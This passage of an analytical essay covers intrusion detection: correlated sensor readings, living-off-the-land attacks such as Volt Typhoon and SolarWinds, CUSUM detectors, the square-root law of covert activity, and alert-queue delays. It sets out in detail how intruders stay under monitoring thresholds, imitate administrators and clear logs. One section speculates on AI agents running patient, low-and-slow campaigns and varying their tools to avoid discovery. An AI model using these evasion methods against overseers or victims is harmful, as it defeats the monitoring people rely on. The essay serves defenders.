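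The nine-detector example assumed, for simplicity, that the readings were independent. At a real company, month-end makes the payroll staff log in late, open more files and send more traffic, so the readings rise together. Suppose every pair of the nine readings has a correlation of 0.3. The variance of their sum is then 9 + 72 × 0.3 = 30.6 instead of 9. With the old threshold of 6.76, the false alarm rate rises from 1.2% to about 11%. Raising the threshold to restore the 1.2% rate cuts the share of spread-out attacks that the sum catches from 77% to 27%. That is only slightly better than the separate alarms, which catch no more than 19%.

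Dependence between readings can also expose an attack. Suppose the traffic leaving a file server closely follows the number of files that staff open, with a correlation of 0.95, and both readings are measured in standard deviations. An intruder copies files, which adds 1 to the traffic reading and nothing to the other. A traffic alarm set at 3 catches this 2.3% of the time. The difference between the readings has a variance of only 2 − 2 × 0.95 = 0.1, so adding 1 moves it by more than three of its own standard deviations. An alarm on the difference, with the same false alarm rate, catches the intruder 56% of the time. Each reading usually looks ordinary alone, so neither detector usually sends an alert.

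Short messages are hard to design when sensors' readings are correlated. Tsitsiklis gives an example in which two sensors always see the same value, 1, 2, 3 or 4, and each can send only a yes or no to a central system. If one sends yes for 1 or 2, and the other sends yes for 1 or 3, the central system can work out the value exactly. If each can report only whether the value is above some level, as an alert does, the central system cannot tell all four values apart. The most useful message may therefore have little to do with how suspicious a reading looks.

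When sensors' readings are independent, designers can consider only rules that send a message when the evidence passes some threshold. That shortcut fails when the readings are dependent. Finding the best rules is then NP-complete, even with two sensors and yes-or-no messages, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. This is a worst-case result, and approximate methods may work well enough in practice.

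Sending raw readings avoids having to design messages, but the defender still has to learn how the readings normally move together. With nine readings, it must estimate the relationships between 36 pairs, and with a thousand, nearly 500,000. These relationships also change as the company changes.

### The cost of moving raw data

Combining raw records helps only if the centre can tell which of them concern the same account or machine. When Canale randomly removed up to 30% of each kind of identifier from the simulated records, the best simple combination still found as many attacks, but its false alarms rose from 31 to 38 a day. Removing the inventory that links devices to their owners raised false alarms by 64%, because evidence about one person then seemed to concern two separate entities. A company that sends all its logs to one place without fixing such gaps will probably notice the extra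 false alarms first.

*Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors* (2017) describes a large organisation that monitored only part of its network flow logs. That part produced 4 to 7 gigabytes a second, which would add up to roughly 350 to 600 terabytes a day. Viswanathan and Varshney list lower bandwidth, lower cost and greater reliability as the advantages of processing data at the sensors.

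Often the centre does not need the raw records. Tsitsiklis notes that if readings are independent and the defender knows what attack to look for, each sensor can send only the probabilities of its observation with and without an attack, and the centre loses nothing, even though the sensor may have read gigabytes to produce them. In the nine-detector example, sending nine numbers raised detection of the spread-out attack from 19% to 77%. Moving or keeping raw records is most justified for detecting attacks that nobody had in mind when they chose the summary, and for comparing sources, such as file access and traffic.

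Computing power is a smaller obstacle than transport and storage. Canale's detectors cost less than $0.0003 per million events to run, excluding transport and storage. Each simulated day, about 420,000 events produced about 4,700 signals, which the centre combined into 85 alerts for further triage. When Canale made the company ten times larger, the computing cost per event hardly changed. But with a limit of ten false alarms a day, the share of attacks found by one of the better combinations fell from 62% to 32%, because each attack had to stand out from ten times as much ordinary activity.

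## Attacks made of ordinary administrative actions

The intruder in the nine-detector example made every reading slightly unusual. Some intruders disturb the readings even less, because they do only what the company's own administrators do. In this technique, called living off the land, attackers use legitimate credentials and tools already present in the victim's systems. Administrators need tools that list accounts, copy files and run programs on remote machines, and an intruder can use the same ones.

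*Joint Guidance Identifying and Mitigating LOTL* (2024), published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) with partner agencies in five countries, explains why these tools attract so little attention. They carry valid digital signatures, IT staff use them legitimately, and security vendors may assume they are safe. Administrators who fear that a detector will block their tools also ask for exceptions. CISA's red teams, which attack networks to test them, found that one tool for running programs on other machines had overly broad exceptions because administrators used it regularly.

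### The same action by an administrator and an intruder

The administrator routinely logs in to Calder's file server remotely, and a thief who does the same with her password may leave an identical record. The evidence for telling them apart is who is using the account, which machine the login came from, and what happened before and after.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Calder's administrators log in to servers remotely 200 times a week, and that an intruder does so twice.

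| Rule | Routine logins flagged | Intruder's logins flagged | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any remote login to a server | 200 | 2 | 1% |
| Only logins from a machine the administrator does not normally use | 10 | 2 | 17% |
| As above, if someone then copies the company's password database | 1 | 2 | 67% |

The detector now also uses where the login came from and what followed, but it is no better at classifying the login itself. If the intruder worked from the administrator's own workstation, the second and third rules would flag neither of the hostile logins.

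One tool may have all the context it needs to detect an attack. CISA's guidance gives the example of a word processor that starts a command window, which then runs commands to identify the user and list accounts. Those commands alone might not justify an alert, but a word processor rarely has reason to start them. An endpoint detector records both the commands and the program that launched them, so if it misses the sequence, the fault is in the detector. A seam exists only when the context is outside the tool, such as in the identity detector's login history or in the administrator's memory of what she did that afternoon.

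### Volt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon, a group that the US government attributes to the Chinese state, carried out the best-documented campaign of this kind. CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), a joint advisory with the National Security Agency, the FBI and other partners, drew on the agencies' work at organisations the group had entered, mostly in communications, energy, transport and water. The US agencies judged with high confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt physical services in a crisis, because its targets and behaviour did not fit ordinary espionage. They found signs that it had kept its access to some victims' networks for at least five years.

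Volt Typhoon's intrusions usually followed a pattern. The group got in through a flaw in a device at the edge of the network, such as a router or firewall, and then connected through the victim's virtual private network (VPN), the encrypted connection that staff use to work from outside. It obtained an administrator's credentials and used them to log in to the domain controller, the server that checks passwords for the whole organisation. It copied the server's database of accounts and scrambled passwords, and probably unscrambled the passwords on its own machines. After that it did little except explore the network and return for fresh passwords. It probably took the database from three of one victim's domain controllers over four years.

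The group entered a water utility's network through the VPN with an administrator's credentials and moved over nine months to a file server, a domain controller and two management servers. One of these was next to the industrial equipment. Connection settings stored on it could have let the intruders reach water treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation.

Volt Typhoon also researched its victims' security measures and normal user behaviour beforehand. In some cases, it may have avoided using stolen credentials outside working hours so as not to trigger alerts for unusual activity.

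The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and international partners published the most recent official account, *Defending Against China Nexus Covert Networks of Compromised Devices*, in April 2026. The NCSC believes that most attackers linked to China, including Volt Typhoon, now route their traffic through networks of hijacked devices, mainly home and small-office routers. The victim sees a router's address instead of the intruder's. These networks change constantly, so a list of known hostile addresses soon goes out of date. The NCSC warns that organisations relying only on static defences such as these lists risk being bypassed, and it advises them to learn what normal traffic through their edge devices looks like, especially VPN traffic.

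Volt Typhoon appears to have remained active throughout. Dragos, an industrial security company, claimed that a group it considers "highly correlated" with Volt Typhoon was still breaking into US electric, oil and gas companies in 2025, according to a press report reposted on SoylentNews.

### How much of it was a seam

For Volt Typhoon, the test for a seam gives different answers at different stages of the attack.

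| Stage | Records | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| Entry through an edge device | Often few, though one firewall's crash logs preserved signs of the break-in | Mostly a blind spot |
| Remote logins with a valid account | User, source address and time of each session | Seam |
| Copying the password database | Entries in an application log on the domain controller | Seam or weak detector |
| Clearing Windows security logs | An entry recording that someone cleared the log | Weak detector |

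The copying of the database is the most instructive stage. Windows recorded the database engine opening and closing a copy in an unusual place, and CISA notes that this application log lasts longer on a machine than the security log. Legitimate backups may create similar entries. But if Calder's backup runs nightly from a single account, a copy made by any other account, or at three in the afternoon, would be rare enough to justify calling the administrator. A defender could write a rule to flag such copies in advance without knowing anything about Volt Typhoon.

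Security staff could get the missing evidence by asking the administrator, but in many organisations nobody does. CISA's red teams and incident responders frequently found that security staff worked separately from IT teams and didn't know enough to establish what normal behaviour was. In large organisations, investigations of suspicious activity could take months while the intruder gained more access. The two teams could close this seam without buying anything.

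Defenders can detect log clearing from a single entry in the Windows security log, without correlating it with other events. CISA advises investigating every such entry, because people seldom clear logs for ordinary reasons. An organisation that collects this entry but has no rule to flag it has a weak detector. If it keeps its logs only on the machine where the intruder is deleting them, it may have no usable evidence left.

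The official accounts do not show how much of the five years was due to seams and how much to blind spots. They probably also make seams look more common than they were, because investigators can describe only the intrusions they found, and they are more likely to find those that left records. Some victims were small organisations with limited security capabilities, which may have had nobody to read the records even where they existed.

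Stopping the group would also have taken more than disabling one account. CISA tells victims to assume the intruders have every password in the organisation, to disconnect the network from the internet if they can, and to reset all accounts. A defender who caught the first copy of the database might have prevented years of access, but only by seriously interrupting the business.

More recent industry reporting suggests that blind spots are becoming more important. Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing “Silent Train” relay network* (2026) describes findings by Black Lotus Labs, the research team of the network company Lumen. Volt Typhoon used previously unknown flaws to take over the systems companies use to manage their networks and computers. It could then control machines and transfer files using those systems' own features, without moving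 between servers and setting off detectors. It left few traces, and in several cases it erased or altered the logs.

Some of this may still be a seam, because a laptop can record the arrival of a strange file from its management system, but a detector that treats everything the management system does as safe will ignore it. The takeover of the management system is harder to see. ExecutiveGov's *CISA, FBI, NSA Flag China's Integrity Tech Cyber Threat* reports a similar weakness in a separate group of intrusions connected to a Chinese security company, in which attackers concentrated on edge devices that victims seldom monitor closely.

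### Following cause and effect

For activity that a machine does record, researchers have tried to give the detector the missing context through a provenance graph, a map of what caused what on a computer. Each program, file and network connection is a point, and each link is an action, such as a program reading a file or starting another program. If a browser saves a file, the file runs as a program, and the program reads a customer list and opens a connection abroad, the graph links the four events in a single chain, even if the program runs for a month before reading the list.

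*HOLMES* (Milajerdi, Gjomemo and colleagues, 2018) is one of the best-known detectors of this type. It searches the audit logs of Windows, Linux and BSD machines for patterns that correspond to steps in an attack, and sorts these steps into seven stages, from the first compromise to the removal of traces. For most patterns, a match counts only if information could have flowed to it from an earlier step. In five days of logs containing about 3 million events, HOLMES flagged 86 suspicious steps.

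HOLMES then scores each connected chain. A stage gets 1 if nothing suspicious happened in it, or 2, 6, 8 or 10 if its worst step was of low, moderate, high or critical severity. The system raises each number to a power that increases from 1.1 for the first stage to 1.7 for the last, then multiplies the results.

- One critical step in the last stage, and nothing else: 10^1.7 ≈ 50
- Four linked steps of moderate severity in the first four stages: 6^1.1 × 6^1.2 × 6^1.3 × 6^1.4 = 6^5 = 7,776

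In its live test, HOLMES raised an alarm when a chain of steps had a threat score above 1,378. Four medium-severity steps in a chain would have exceeded that threshold, but a single severe step would not. This scoring is well suited to detecting attacks in which no single action looks serious, provided that each action matches some suspicious pattern.

Milajerdi and colleagues first ran HOLMES on 20 days of logs from seven machines, where a professional red team had carried out nine attacks. The attacks made up less than 0.001% of the data. The lowest score for an attack was 608 and the highest for a harmless chain was 338, so any threshold between them separated attacks from harmless chains without error. Since the researchers chose the threshold after seeing these scores, the two-week live test that followed is better evidence. They fixed the settings in advance, did not know what the red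 team would do, and observed no missed attacks.

The live test produced some false alarms, which came from system administrators who had logged in remotely from addresses that HOLMES did not trust. HOLMES added up the severity of everything they did afterwards. Milajerdi and colleagues propose trusting a session once the server has checked the user's credentials. This would remove those false alarms, but it would also extend trust to an intruder who logs in with stolen administrator credentials, as Volt Typhoon did at the water utility.

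HOLMES also assumes that the machine is clean at the start and that nobody has tampered with the operating system's core or its audit logs. An intruder already inside when monitoring begins breaks the first assumption. Sending audit records to another machine as they are created would protect the records already sent, but an intruder who could switch off auditing could still stop new ones from being created.

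### Results outside the laboratory

Newer detectors of this type learn what normal chains look like and flag departures from them. Many have near-perfect reported scores. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026), an audit of how researchers evaluate these detectors, points out that an operator cannot tell from such a score alone how often the detector will raise an alert, how soon it will notice an attack, or whether its threshold will still work over a longer period.

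Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Should We Need to Go*, tested five leading detectors on logs from customers of a large technology company. One test used a real attack that hijacked more than 2,000 cloud machines to mine cryptocurrency. Another used a long-running theft of information by an intruder who got in before any such detector was in place. The five detectors averaged 61% on the mining attack and 57% on the theft, using the same ranking score as Uetz and colleagues, on which guessing gets 50%.

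One of them, Nodlink, did much better than the rest, scoring 92% and 94%. It analyses the wording of commands and file names as well as the links between events. But in the theft case, Nodlink flagged about 11 of the 12 malicious processes and about 1,540 harmless ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred was correct.

Grouping alerts can make them more manageable. On the mining attack, Nodlink produced about 27,000 correct detections and 40,000 false ones on a single machine, largely because the same programs ran repeatedly. Grouping reduced these to 112 malicious items and 321 harmless ones, so about a quarter of the items an analyst reviewed would be malicious.

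Ordinary changes caused false alarms. On a computer where unfamiliar programs appeared every day, three of the five detectors wrongly flagged more than 23% of harmless activity. About half of the false alarms from two of them came from rare but legitimate activity, including a Windows process that ran over 2,000 scripts to collect hardware information. An intruder living off the land tries to resemble this kind of automated maintenance.

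The theft test also bears on Volt Typhoon because the activity of an intruder who has been present for years becomes part of what the defender records as normal. Nodlink still detected the theft after training on contaminated logs, because the malicious activity was rare relative to everything else on the machine. When Xiao and colleagues instead trained it on clean logs from a test machine, its score fell from 94% to 55%. At least in this case, using logs from the monitored machine mattered more than using clean logs.

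None of these tests reproduced a campaign like Volt Typhoon's. The red team, the miners and the thief all brought malicious programs, which give a detector more to find than a valid login and a few built-in tools. Other studies have found that attackers can make such detectors less effective by adapting their behaviour to them, a problem that Xiao and colleagues excluded from their tests. Provenance graphs are promising for reconstructing an intrusion once something has raised suspicion, but there is little evidence so far that they can, on their own, detect a careful attacker posing as a legitimate user.

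### Baselines and logging without integration

A sceptic can reply that most of these victims did not need an integrated defender and should have done the basics first. CISA and its partners recommend keeping detailed logs, copying them to a separate store that intruders cannot alter, and establishing a baseline of what each account, tool and machine normally does. They also recommend making normal activity more predictable by allowing only a few administrative tools, restricting domain administrators to domain controllers, and giving administrators dedicated workstations for sensitive work.

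Making administrators' behaviour more predictable can help more than improving the detector. In the earlier example, ten of the administrators' 200 weekly logins came from unexpected machines, so the intruder's two logins made up only 17% of the alerts. If Calder required its administrators to use dedicated workstations, and exceptions fell to one a fortnight, those two logins would make up 80% of the alerts. The identity detector could apply the same rule as before, without help from any other tool. Dividing the network into closed sections works in a similar way, because an intruder has to try routes that legitimate users do not need, and the firewall records each attempt it blocks.

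CISA's red-team assessments provide some support for this view. The red teams frequently lived off the land, and defenders rarely noticed them. In many assessments, the organisation had no baseline for recognising unusual activity. In others, nobody had tuned the detectors, and staff had more alerts than they could handle. These organisations had failed at the basics, so their results are weak evidence that good baselines and logging would not have been enough.

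However, the joint guidance warns that no solution is foolproof and that even organisations with mature defences find it hard to tell an intruder from an administrator. It also states that detecting these attacks requires analysing several sources of data in context, and it recommends bringing logs together and combining network records with records from individual machines. These recommendations are a good argument that organisations do not need to buy a single defender that runs everything, but they still support joining evidence, since much of the work consists of doing so.

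Baselines also need updating as staff change jobs and companies install new software, and someone has to decide whether each deviation is an attack or a legitimate change. Better logging may cost extra, as it did for the victims of Storm-0558 who had not bought the mailbox log. A water utility with two IT staff can probably manage a rule about copies of its password database, but would find it much harder to keep a continuous record of how every account behaves.

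## Attacks spread thinly over time

Even a defender who knows what every account normally does usually checks only an hour's or a day's activity at a time. An intruder can spread an attack out so that little happens in any one period, an approach security staff call "low and slow".

### Counters that reset

Calder's network detector raises an alert when an account contacts 20 machines in a day, but its count resets at midnight. An account that contacts 15 machines just before midnight and 15 others just after triggers no alert, even though it has contacted 30 within minutes. A sliding window, which always covers the last 24 hours, would detect this but still miss the earlier intruder who contacts only five new machines a day. Correlators also use time windows, and one that grouped alerts by the hour would not have linked the two products' alerts at Target.

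Log retention limits how far back defenders can connect events. Once Calder deletes its logs, it can no longer use them to link an attacker's earlier steps to later ones. Many companies keep their old logs, but in an archive that takes days to search and that nobody opens without a reason.

A company can, however, track a slow attack without keeping every record, by updating one running total per account each day. These totals take almost no space.

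### The cumulative-sum detector

E. S. Page, a statistician at Cambridge, published the standard method, the cumulative-sum detector (CUSUM), in 1954 to help factories notice when the quality of their output had slipped.

1. Take the account's reading for the day, measured in standard deviations from its normal average.
2. Subtract an allowance, normally half of the change that the defender wants to catch. To catch an intruder who adds 1 to each reading, the allowance is 0.5.
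3. Add the result to the running total. If the total falls below zero, set it to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

Here is the method on nine days of invented readings, with a threshold of 5.

| Day | Reading | Reading minus 0.5 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
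| 6 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 2.3 |
| 7 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 4.1 |
| 9 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 5.3 (alarm) |

No single reading comes near 3, the level at which the separate detectors in the earlier example raised alerts. The allowance pulls a harmless account's total back towards zero. Because the total cannot fall below zero, a quiet month cannot offset an intruder's later activity.

A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but a longer delay. *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2025) gives exact formulas for both under continuous monitoring, and the formulas are close enough for daily readings. The table applies them to an intruder who adds 1 to every reading, and compares CUSUM with an alarm based on each day's reading alone.

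| Time between false alarms on one account | False alarms across Calder's 400 accounts | Average delay, CUSUM | Average delay, one-day alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 days | One every 2.5 days | 10 days | 55 days |
| 10,000 days | One every 25 days | 15 days | 305 days |
| 100,000 days | One every 250 days | 20 days | About 5 years |

Cutting false alarms tenfold adds only about five days to CUSUM's detection delay, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the time between false alarms. For a given rate of false alarms, CUSUM has the shortest worst-case average delay of any rule, provided that the defender knows what readings look like before and after the intruder arrives.

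An intruder may respond by disturbing the readings less. Suppose Calder accepts one false alarm per account every 1,000 days and has tuned the detector to the exact size of the disturbance, which is a generous assumption.

| Added to each day's reading | Average delay | Total added before detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 days | 10 |
| 0.3 | 65 days | 20 |
| 0.1 | 243 days | 24 |
| 0.03 | 578 days | 17 |
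| 0.01 | 818 days | 8 |

In the last row the detector is nearly useless, since the alarm comes not much sooner than a false one would have. But the intruder also achieves little. Ramtin and colleagues show that when an adversary knows the time between false alarms and plans around it, the greatest total it can reach before detection grows with the square root of that time. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) extends the analysis to readings taken at intervals. Against a disturbance that shrinks in this way, the detection delay grows in proportion to the time between false alarms rather than to its logarithm, so reducing false alarms lengthens the delay much more.

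*Real-Time Detection of Hybrid and Stealthy Cyber-Attacks in Smart Grid* (2018) describes an attacker who alternates between activity and rest so that the running total never reaches the threshold. The detector still limits the attacker's average activity. With an allowance of 0.5, the total stays below the threshold only if activity averages no more than about 0.5 a day over the long run, including rest periods.

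### The square-root law

Even a defender with perfect memory cannot detect everything, but the amount that an intruder can hide grows more slowly than the time available.

Suppose each period produces a reading with a standard deviation of 1, and the defender adds up *n* of them. As in the nine-detector example, the variances add, so the total from harmless activity has a standard deviation of √*n*. An intruder who wants the total to look normal must keep the extra activity within roughly that amount, which is 10 units over 100 periods and 100 units over 10,000. Making the attack a hundred times longer therefore lets the intruder hide only ten times as much activity, so the average per period has to fall from 0.1 to 0.01.

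Andrew Ker, a computer scientist at Oxford, found this law while studying steganography, which is hiding messages inside ordinary files such as photographs. According to his slides *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* (Ker, 2010), he conjectured it in 2005 and first proved a version in 2006. In the simplest case, the file is a string of *n* random bits and the message disturbs *m* of them. As the file gets longer, some detector becomes almost perfectly accurate if *m* grows faster than √*n*, but every detector ends up doing little better than guessing if *m* grows more slowly. Later proofs covered files in which each pixel depends on its neighbour, and tests on real images found the same pattern. Under mild conditions, the law also holds when a message is divided among many files and the observer pools the evidence. This is similar to an intruder dividing the work among many accounts.

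Bash, Goeckel and Towsley proved a similar law for radio in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (2012). A sender who must stay hidden in background noise can deliver a number of bits proportional to √*n* in *n* uses of the channel. A sender who tries to exceed that rate of growth either becomes detectable or sends too faintly for the recipient to read the message. Bash, Goeckel and colleagues explain in *Hiding Information in Noise* (2015) that an observer looking for the transmission needs only a meter of total power, as long as the observer knows the normal noise level.

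A recent result applies more closely to company logs, which contain counts of events. *Fundamental Limits of Covert queueing under Busy-Period Observations* (2026) considers somebody who slips extra jobs into a queue while an observer either counts the jobs served in each busy spell or times the spells. Again, the number of jobs that can stay hidden grows with the square root of the number of spells.

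The law limits the volume of hidden activity, which is different from the harm it does. The few copies Volt Typhoon made of a password database would add very little to a running total of activity.

### How much a short memory costs

If the defence discards its totals every 100 periods, the intruder can hide about √100 = 10 units in each window and start again in the next.

| Length of each window | Hidden activity over 10,000 periods |
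|---|---|
| 100 periods | 100 windows × 10 = 1,000 |
| 1,000 periods | 10 windows × 32 ≈ 320 |
| 10,000 periods | 1 window × 100 = 100 |

A defence with a memory of 100 periods lets through ten times as much as one with a memory of all 10,000, because √(10,000 ÷ 100) = 10. If each period is an hour, the shorter memory covers about four days and the longer one nearly 14 months.

The factor of ten overstates the advantage of a long memory, because a defence with 100 short windows has 100 chances to catch the intruder. It also has 100 chances to raise a false alarm, so it needs a higher threshold in each window. Suppose each defence is allowed a 1% chance of raising any false alarm over the whole 10,000 periods, and the intruder accepts a 50% chance of being detected. The intruder can then hide about 1,260 units from the defence with short windows and 230 from the one with a long memory, a ratio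 of between five and six. The advantage of a long memory is still large, but the square root only approximates it.

### Baselines that drift

All of this assumes that the defender knows the normal average and that it stays put, which it seldom does at a real company.

Suppose Calder's estimate of an account's normal level is off by an unknown amount with a standard deviation of 0.05, and this error lasts for the whole observation. Over 100 periods, it raises the uncertainty in the total only from 10 to about 11. Over 10,000 periods, it raises the uncertainty from 100 to about 510, because the error accumulates in every period. After 400 periods, uncertainty about the normal level contributes more than the random noise, and the amount of activity an attacker can hide then grows almost in proportion to time.

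Research on covert radio helps show which kinds of drift matter. In *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016), Sobers, Bash and colleagues note that an observer who does not initially know the noise level can measure it during quiet periods, which restores the square-root limit. They then added a jammer that changes its noise power at random from one time slot to the next, so measurements from other slots no longer help. The hidden sender could then transmit covertly at a constant power, however long the message was and whatever detector the observer used. By contrast, *Fundamental Scaling Laws of Covert Communication in the Presence of Block Fading* (2024) found that the square-root limit still holds when the strength of the radio channel varies but nobody is jamming.

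Calder can therefore correct a constant error in its baseline if it has data from a period known to be clean. Unpredictable changes in the error are worse for Calder, but they help the intruder less if the intruder will accept almost no risk of detection. *On Covert Communication with Noise Uncertainty* (2016) found that an uncertain noise level allows covert communication at a constant rate with a low risk of detection, but that this rate falls to zero as the accepted risk does.

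Comparing an account with similar accounts removes some of the drift, such as the month-end rise in activity that all payroll clerks share. Updating the baseline automatically is riskier. An average of the last 30 days adapts as readily to an intruder whose activity rises slowly as it does to a new software package, so it can miss slow attacks just as a short detection window can.

The law may not apply to an intruder who replaces normal activity instead of adding to it. Ker points out that a hidden message is undetectable if the file carrying it exactly matches ordinary files, and that the message's length can then grow in proportion to the space available. He doubts that anyone can know the distribution of real files that precisely. It is similarly doubtful that an intruder could know a payroll clerk's habits that well, although stolen data sent out inside a regular backup might come close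 to matching normal activity.

### SolarWinds, 2020

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor their networks. By the company's timeline, intruders were inside its systems by September 2019. They first tested whether they could alter Orion without anyone noticing, and from March 2020 the company unknowingly distributed updates that contained a back door. Up to 18,000 customers installed them. The US government attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service and counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies that the intruders went on to exploit.

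After installation, the back door did nothing for up to two weeks. A customer who tested the update for a few days would have seen no unusual traffic, and a correlator with a window of an hour or a day would not have linked the first odd connection to the update. Once the back door began communicating, its traffic resembled Orion's own. The intruders then pursued only a small share of the infected customers.

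Several organisations noticed signs of the attack in the nine months before it became public. Volexity, a security company, investigated a break-in at an American think tank in the summer of 2020 and suspected its Orion server, but could not work out how the intruders had got in. *Wired* reported in 2023 that the US Department of Justice had found strange traffic from an Orion server in May 2020 and asked SolarWinds about it, and that the company's engineers found no flaw. In autumn 2020 Palo Alto Networks, another security company, blocked an attack on its own Orion server and notified SolarWinds.

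One suspicious server could have had many explanations, but three suspicious servers at unrelated organisations, all running the same program, would have pointed to that program. This was probably a seam between organisations, because SolarWinds had received at least two of the reports and had the authority to withdraw its updates. But comparing the reports might not have led its engineers to the back door, which they had already failed to find once.

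A single event finally exposed the operation. In late 2020 FireEye, the security company whose product had raised the alerts at Target, noticed that somebody had registered a second phone to receive login codes for an employee's account. The employee knew nothing about it. FireEye's staff traced the intrusion to their Orion server, analysed the software and found the back door, which they made public on 13 December.

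The attack is good evidence that intruders can evade short detection windows by waiting, but weaker evidence for the square-root law. The intruders hid mainly behind a trusted program, Orion, and a running total of its traffic might have shown nothing unusual. Keeping logs for longer mattered more afterwards, when victims wanted to know what the intruders had done months earlier. In August 2021 the White House budget office told federal agencies to keep most logs searchable for 12 months and archived for another 18.

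### Patience and AI attackers

Attackers could already wait a long time between actions without AI. The SolarWinds back door needed only a timer, and human teams have been patient enough to keep access for years. AI agents might still make slow attacks more common, because an agent has no salary and does not get bored, so it could wait months between actions at little cost.

An agent also gets diminishing returns from its patience. By the square-root law, a campaign ten times as long can hide only about three times as much. Meanwhile, the victim may patch the flaw, change the password, replace the machine or find the intruder by chance. Suppose these events together give the intruder a 5% chance of losing access each month, and the attack pays off only if access lasts to the end. Counting what can stay hidden in one month as 1 unit:

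| Length of campaign | Hidden activity | Chance of keeping access | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 | 95% | 0.95 |
| 4 months | 2 | 81% | 1.63 |
| 10 months | 3.2 | 60% | 1.89 |
| 24 months | 4.9 | 29% | 1.43 |
| 36 months | 6 | 16% | 0.95 |

With these invented figures, the best campaign length is about ten months, and a three-year campaign is worth no more than a one-month one. A thief who keeps whatever has already left the network can plan for longer, about two years at the same monthly risk. Neither result depends on whether the intruder is a person or a program. Easier waiting makes it practical for the agent to stay for the best length, but does not increase that length.

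AI might help more by letting one attacker run many slow campaigns at once, so that losing access to one victim matters less. But the campaigns probably share tools or addresses, so one discovery can expose the others. FireEye's discovery revealed the SolarWinds back door to every other victim within days. If an attacker uses one method against 100 companies, and each has a 1% chance of discovering it in a given month, there is a 63% chance that at least one will discover it that month. An agent could reduce this risk by using different tools for each victim, which takes more work but may be easier for a program than for a human team.

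## The delay between detecting an attack and stopping it

Rather than wait for months, an intruder can try to finish before anyone responds. The first alert may come within minutes, but the attack continues while defenders pass the case from one to another. Sometimes nobody responds at all, as with Target's alerts in 2013 and the missed escalations in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

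### A race at Calder

Suppose an intruder takes over a Calder laptop and needs 30 minutes to reach the file server and copy the payroll records. The endpoint detector raises an alert after 2 minutes. The correlator takes 15 minutes to connect it with other alerts, the analyst takes 40 to triage the case, and the on-call engineer takes 20 to approve cutting off the laptop.

- 2 + 15 + 40 + 20 = 77 minutes

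Calder then buys an AI tool that does the triage in 1 minute.

- 2 + 15 + 1 + 20 = 38 minutes

The tool has halved the response time, but the intruder still finishes eight minutes before Calder can stop the attack. To stop it in time, Calder would also have to speed up correlation or approval.

Real intruders vary in how long they take, so the last column below assumes an average of 30 minutes, with the same chance of finishing in any given minute however long they have already spent.

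| Calder's process | Response time | Stops a 30-minute attack? | Share of varied attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77 minutes | No | 8% |
| No approval step | 57 minutes | No | 15% |
| One-minute triage | 38 minutes | No | 28% |
| One-minute triage and no approval step | 18 minutes | Yes | 55% |

Faster triage helps in the last column because some intruders take longer than 38 minutes. If every attack took between 25 and 35 minutes, faster triage alone would stop none of them, but also removing the approval step would stop them all.

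Calder could also slow the intruder down. If an extra login check on the file server delayed the attack by ten minutes, a 38-minute response would be quick enough. In *Attackers Went Agentic First*, the security company Binary Defense makes a related argument about intruders who telephone a help desk and talk its staff into resetting an employee's login. A faster triage tool does little to stop them, but the help desk can prevent the break-in by calling the employee back on a known number.

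### The queue in front of the analyst

Most of the analyst's 40 minutes may be waiting time. If she can handle 10 alerts an hour, each takes her about six minutes, and an alert waits behind others for the remaining 34.

In the simplest queue model, alerts arrive at random, handling times vary at random, and one analyst takes the alerts in order. An alert then takes an average of 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals) hours from arrival to the end of triage, with capacity and arrivals both measured in alerts per hour.

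| Alerts arriving per hour | Average time to finish triage |
|---|---|
| 5 | 12 minutes |
| 8.5 | 40 minutes |
| 9 | 1 hour |
| 9.9 | 10 hours |
| 10 or more | Keeps growing |

If an analyst can clear 10 alerts an hour, an increase from 9 alerts an hour to 9.9 adds only about 22 a day but makes the average delay ten times as long. When she falls behind in a busy hour, she needs spare capacity to catch up, and the increase cuts that capacity from one alert an hour to one every ten hours.

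The ten-hour figure is a long-run average, and the queue would approach it only after months at that level. A sudden burst causes trouble much sooner. If 30 extra alerts arrive together, they add three hours of work, so the next alert waits three hours longer. The analyst needs about 30 hours to clear the backlog if 9 more alerts arrive every hour, or six hours if 5 do. The delay is the same whether a faulty rule, a software update or an intruder set off the 30 alerts.

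Few analysts work strictly in order of arrival, and handling urgent alerts first helps a lot. Suppose one alert an hour is urgent and the analyst always takes it next. On average, the analyst finishes it about 12 minutes after it arrives when there are 9 alerts an hour, and about 13 minutes after when extra minor alerts raise the total to 9.9. For all other alerts, the average rises from just over an hour to about 11 hours. The extra alerts therefore do little harm if the important one is labelled correctly. But in the tests by Uetz and colleagues, the detectors' severity labels were only a moderate guide to real attacks, so some important alerts will be in the slow queue.

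An AI tool that triages an alert in a minute can handle 60 an hour, so the queue almost disappears and a few extra alerts don't noticeably lengthen it. Shortening the queue is a better reason to automate triage than saving five minutes of reading on each alert.

However, the engineer has a queue too. Suppose he can decide six requests an hour but receives only three, which gives the average of 20 minutes used above. If the new tool finds more suspicious cases and sends him five an hour, the average rises to an hour. Calder's response then takes 2 + 15 + 1 + 60 = 78 minutes, one minute longer than before it bought the tool.

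### How quickly intruders move

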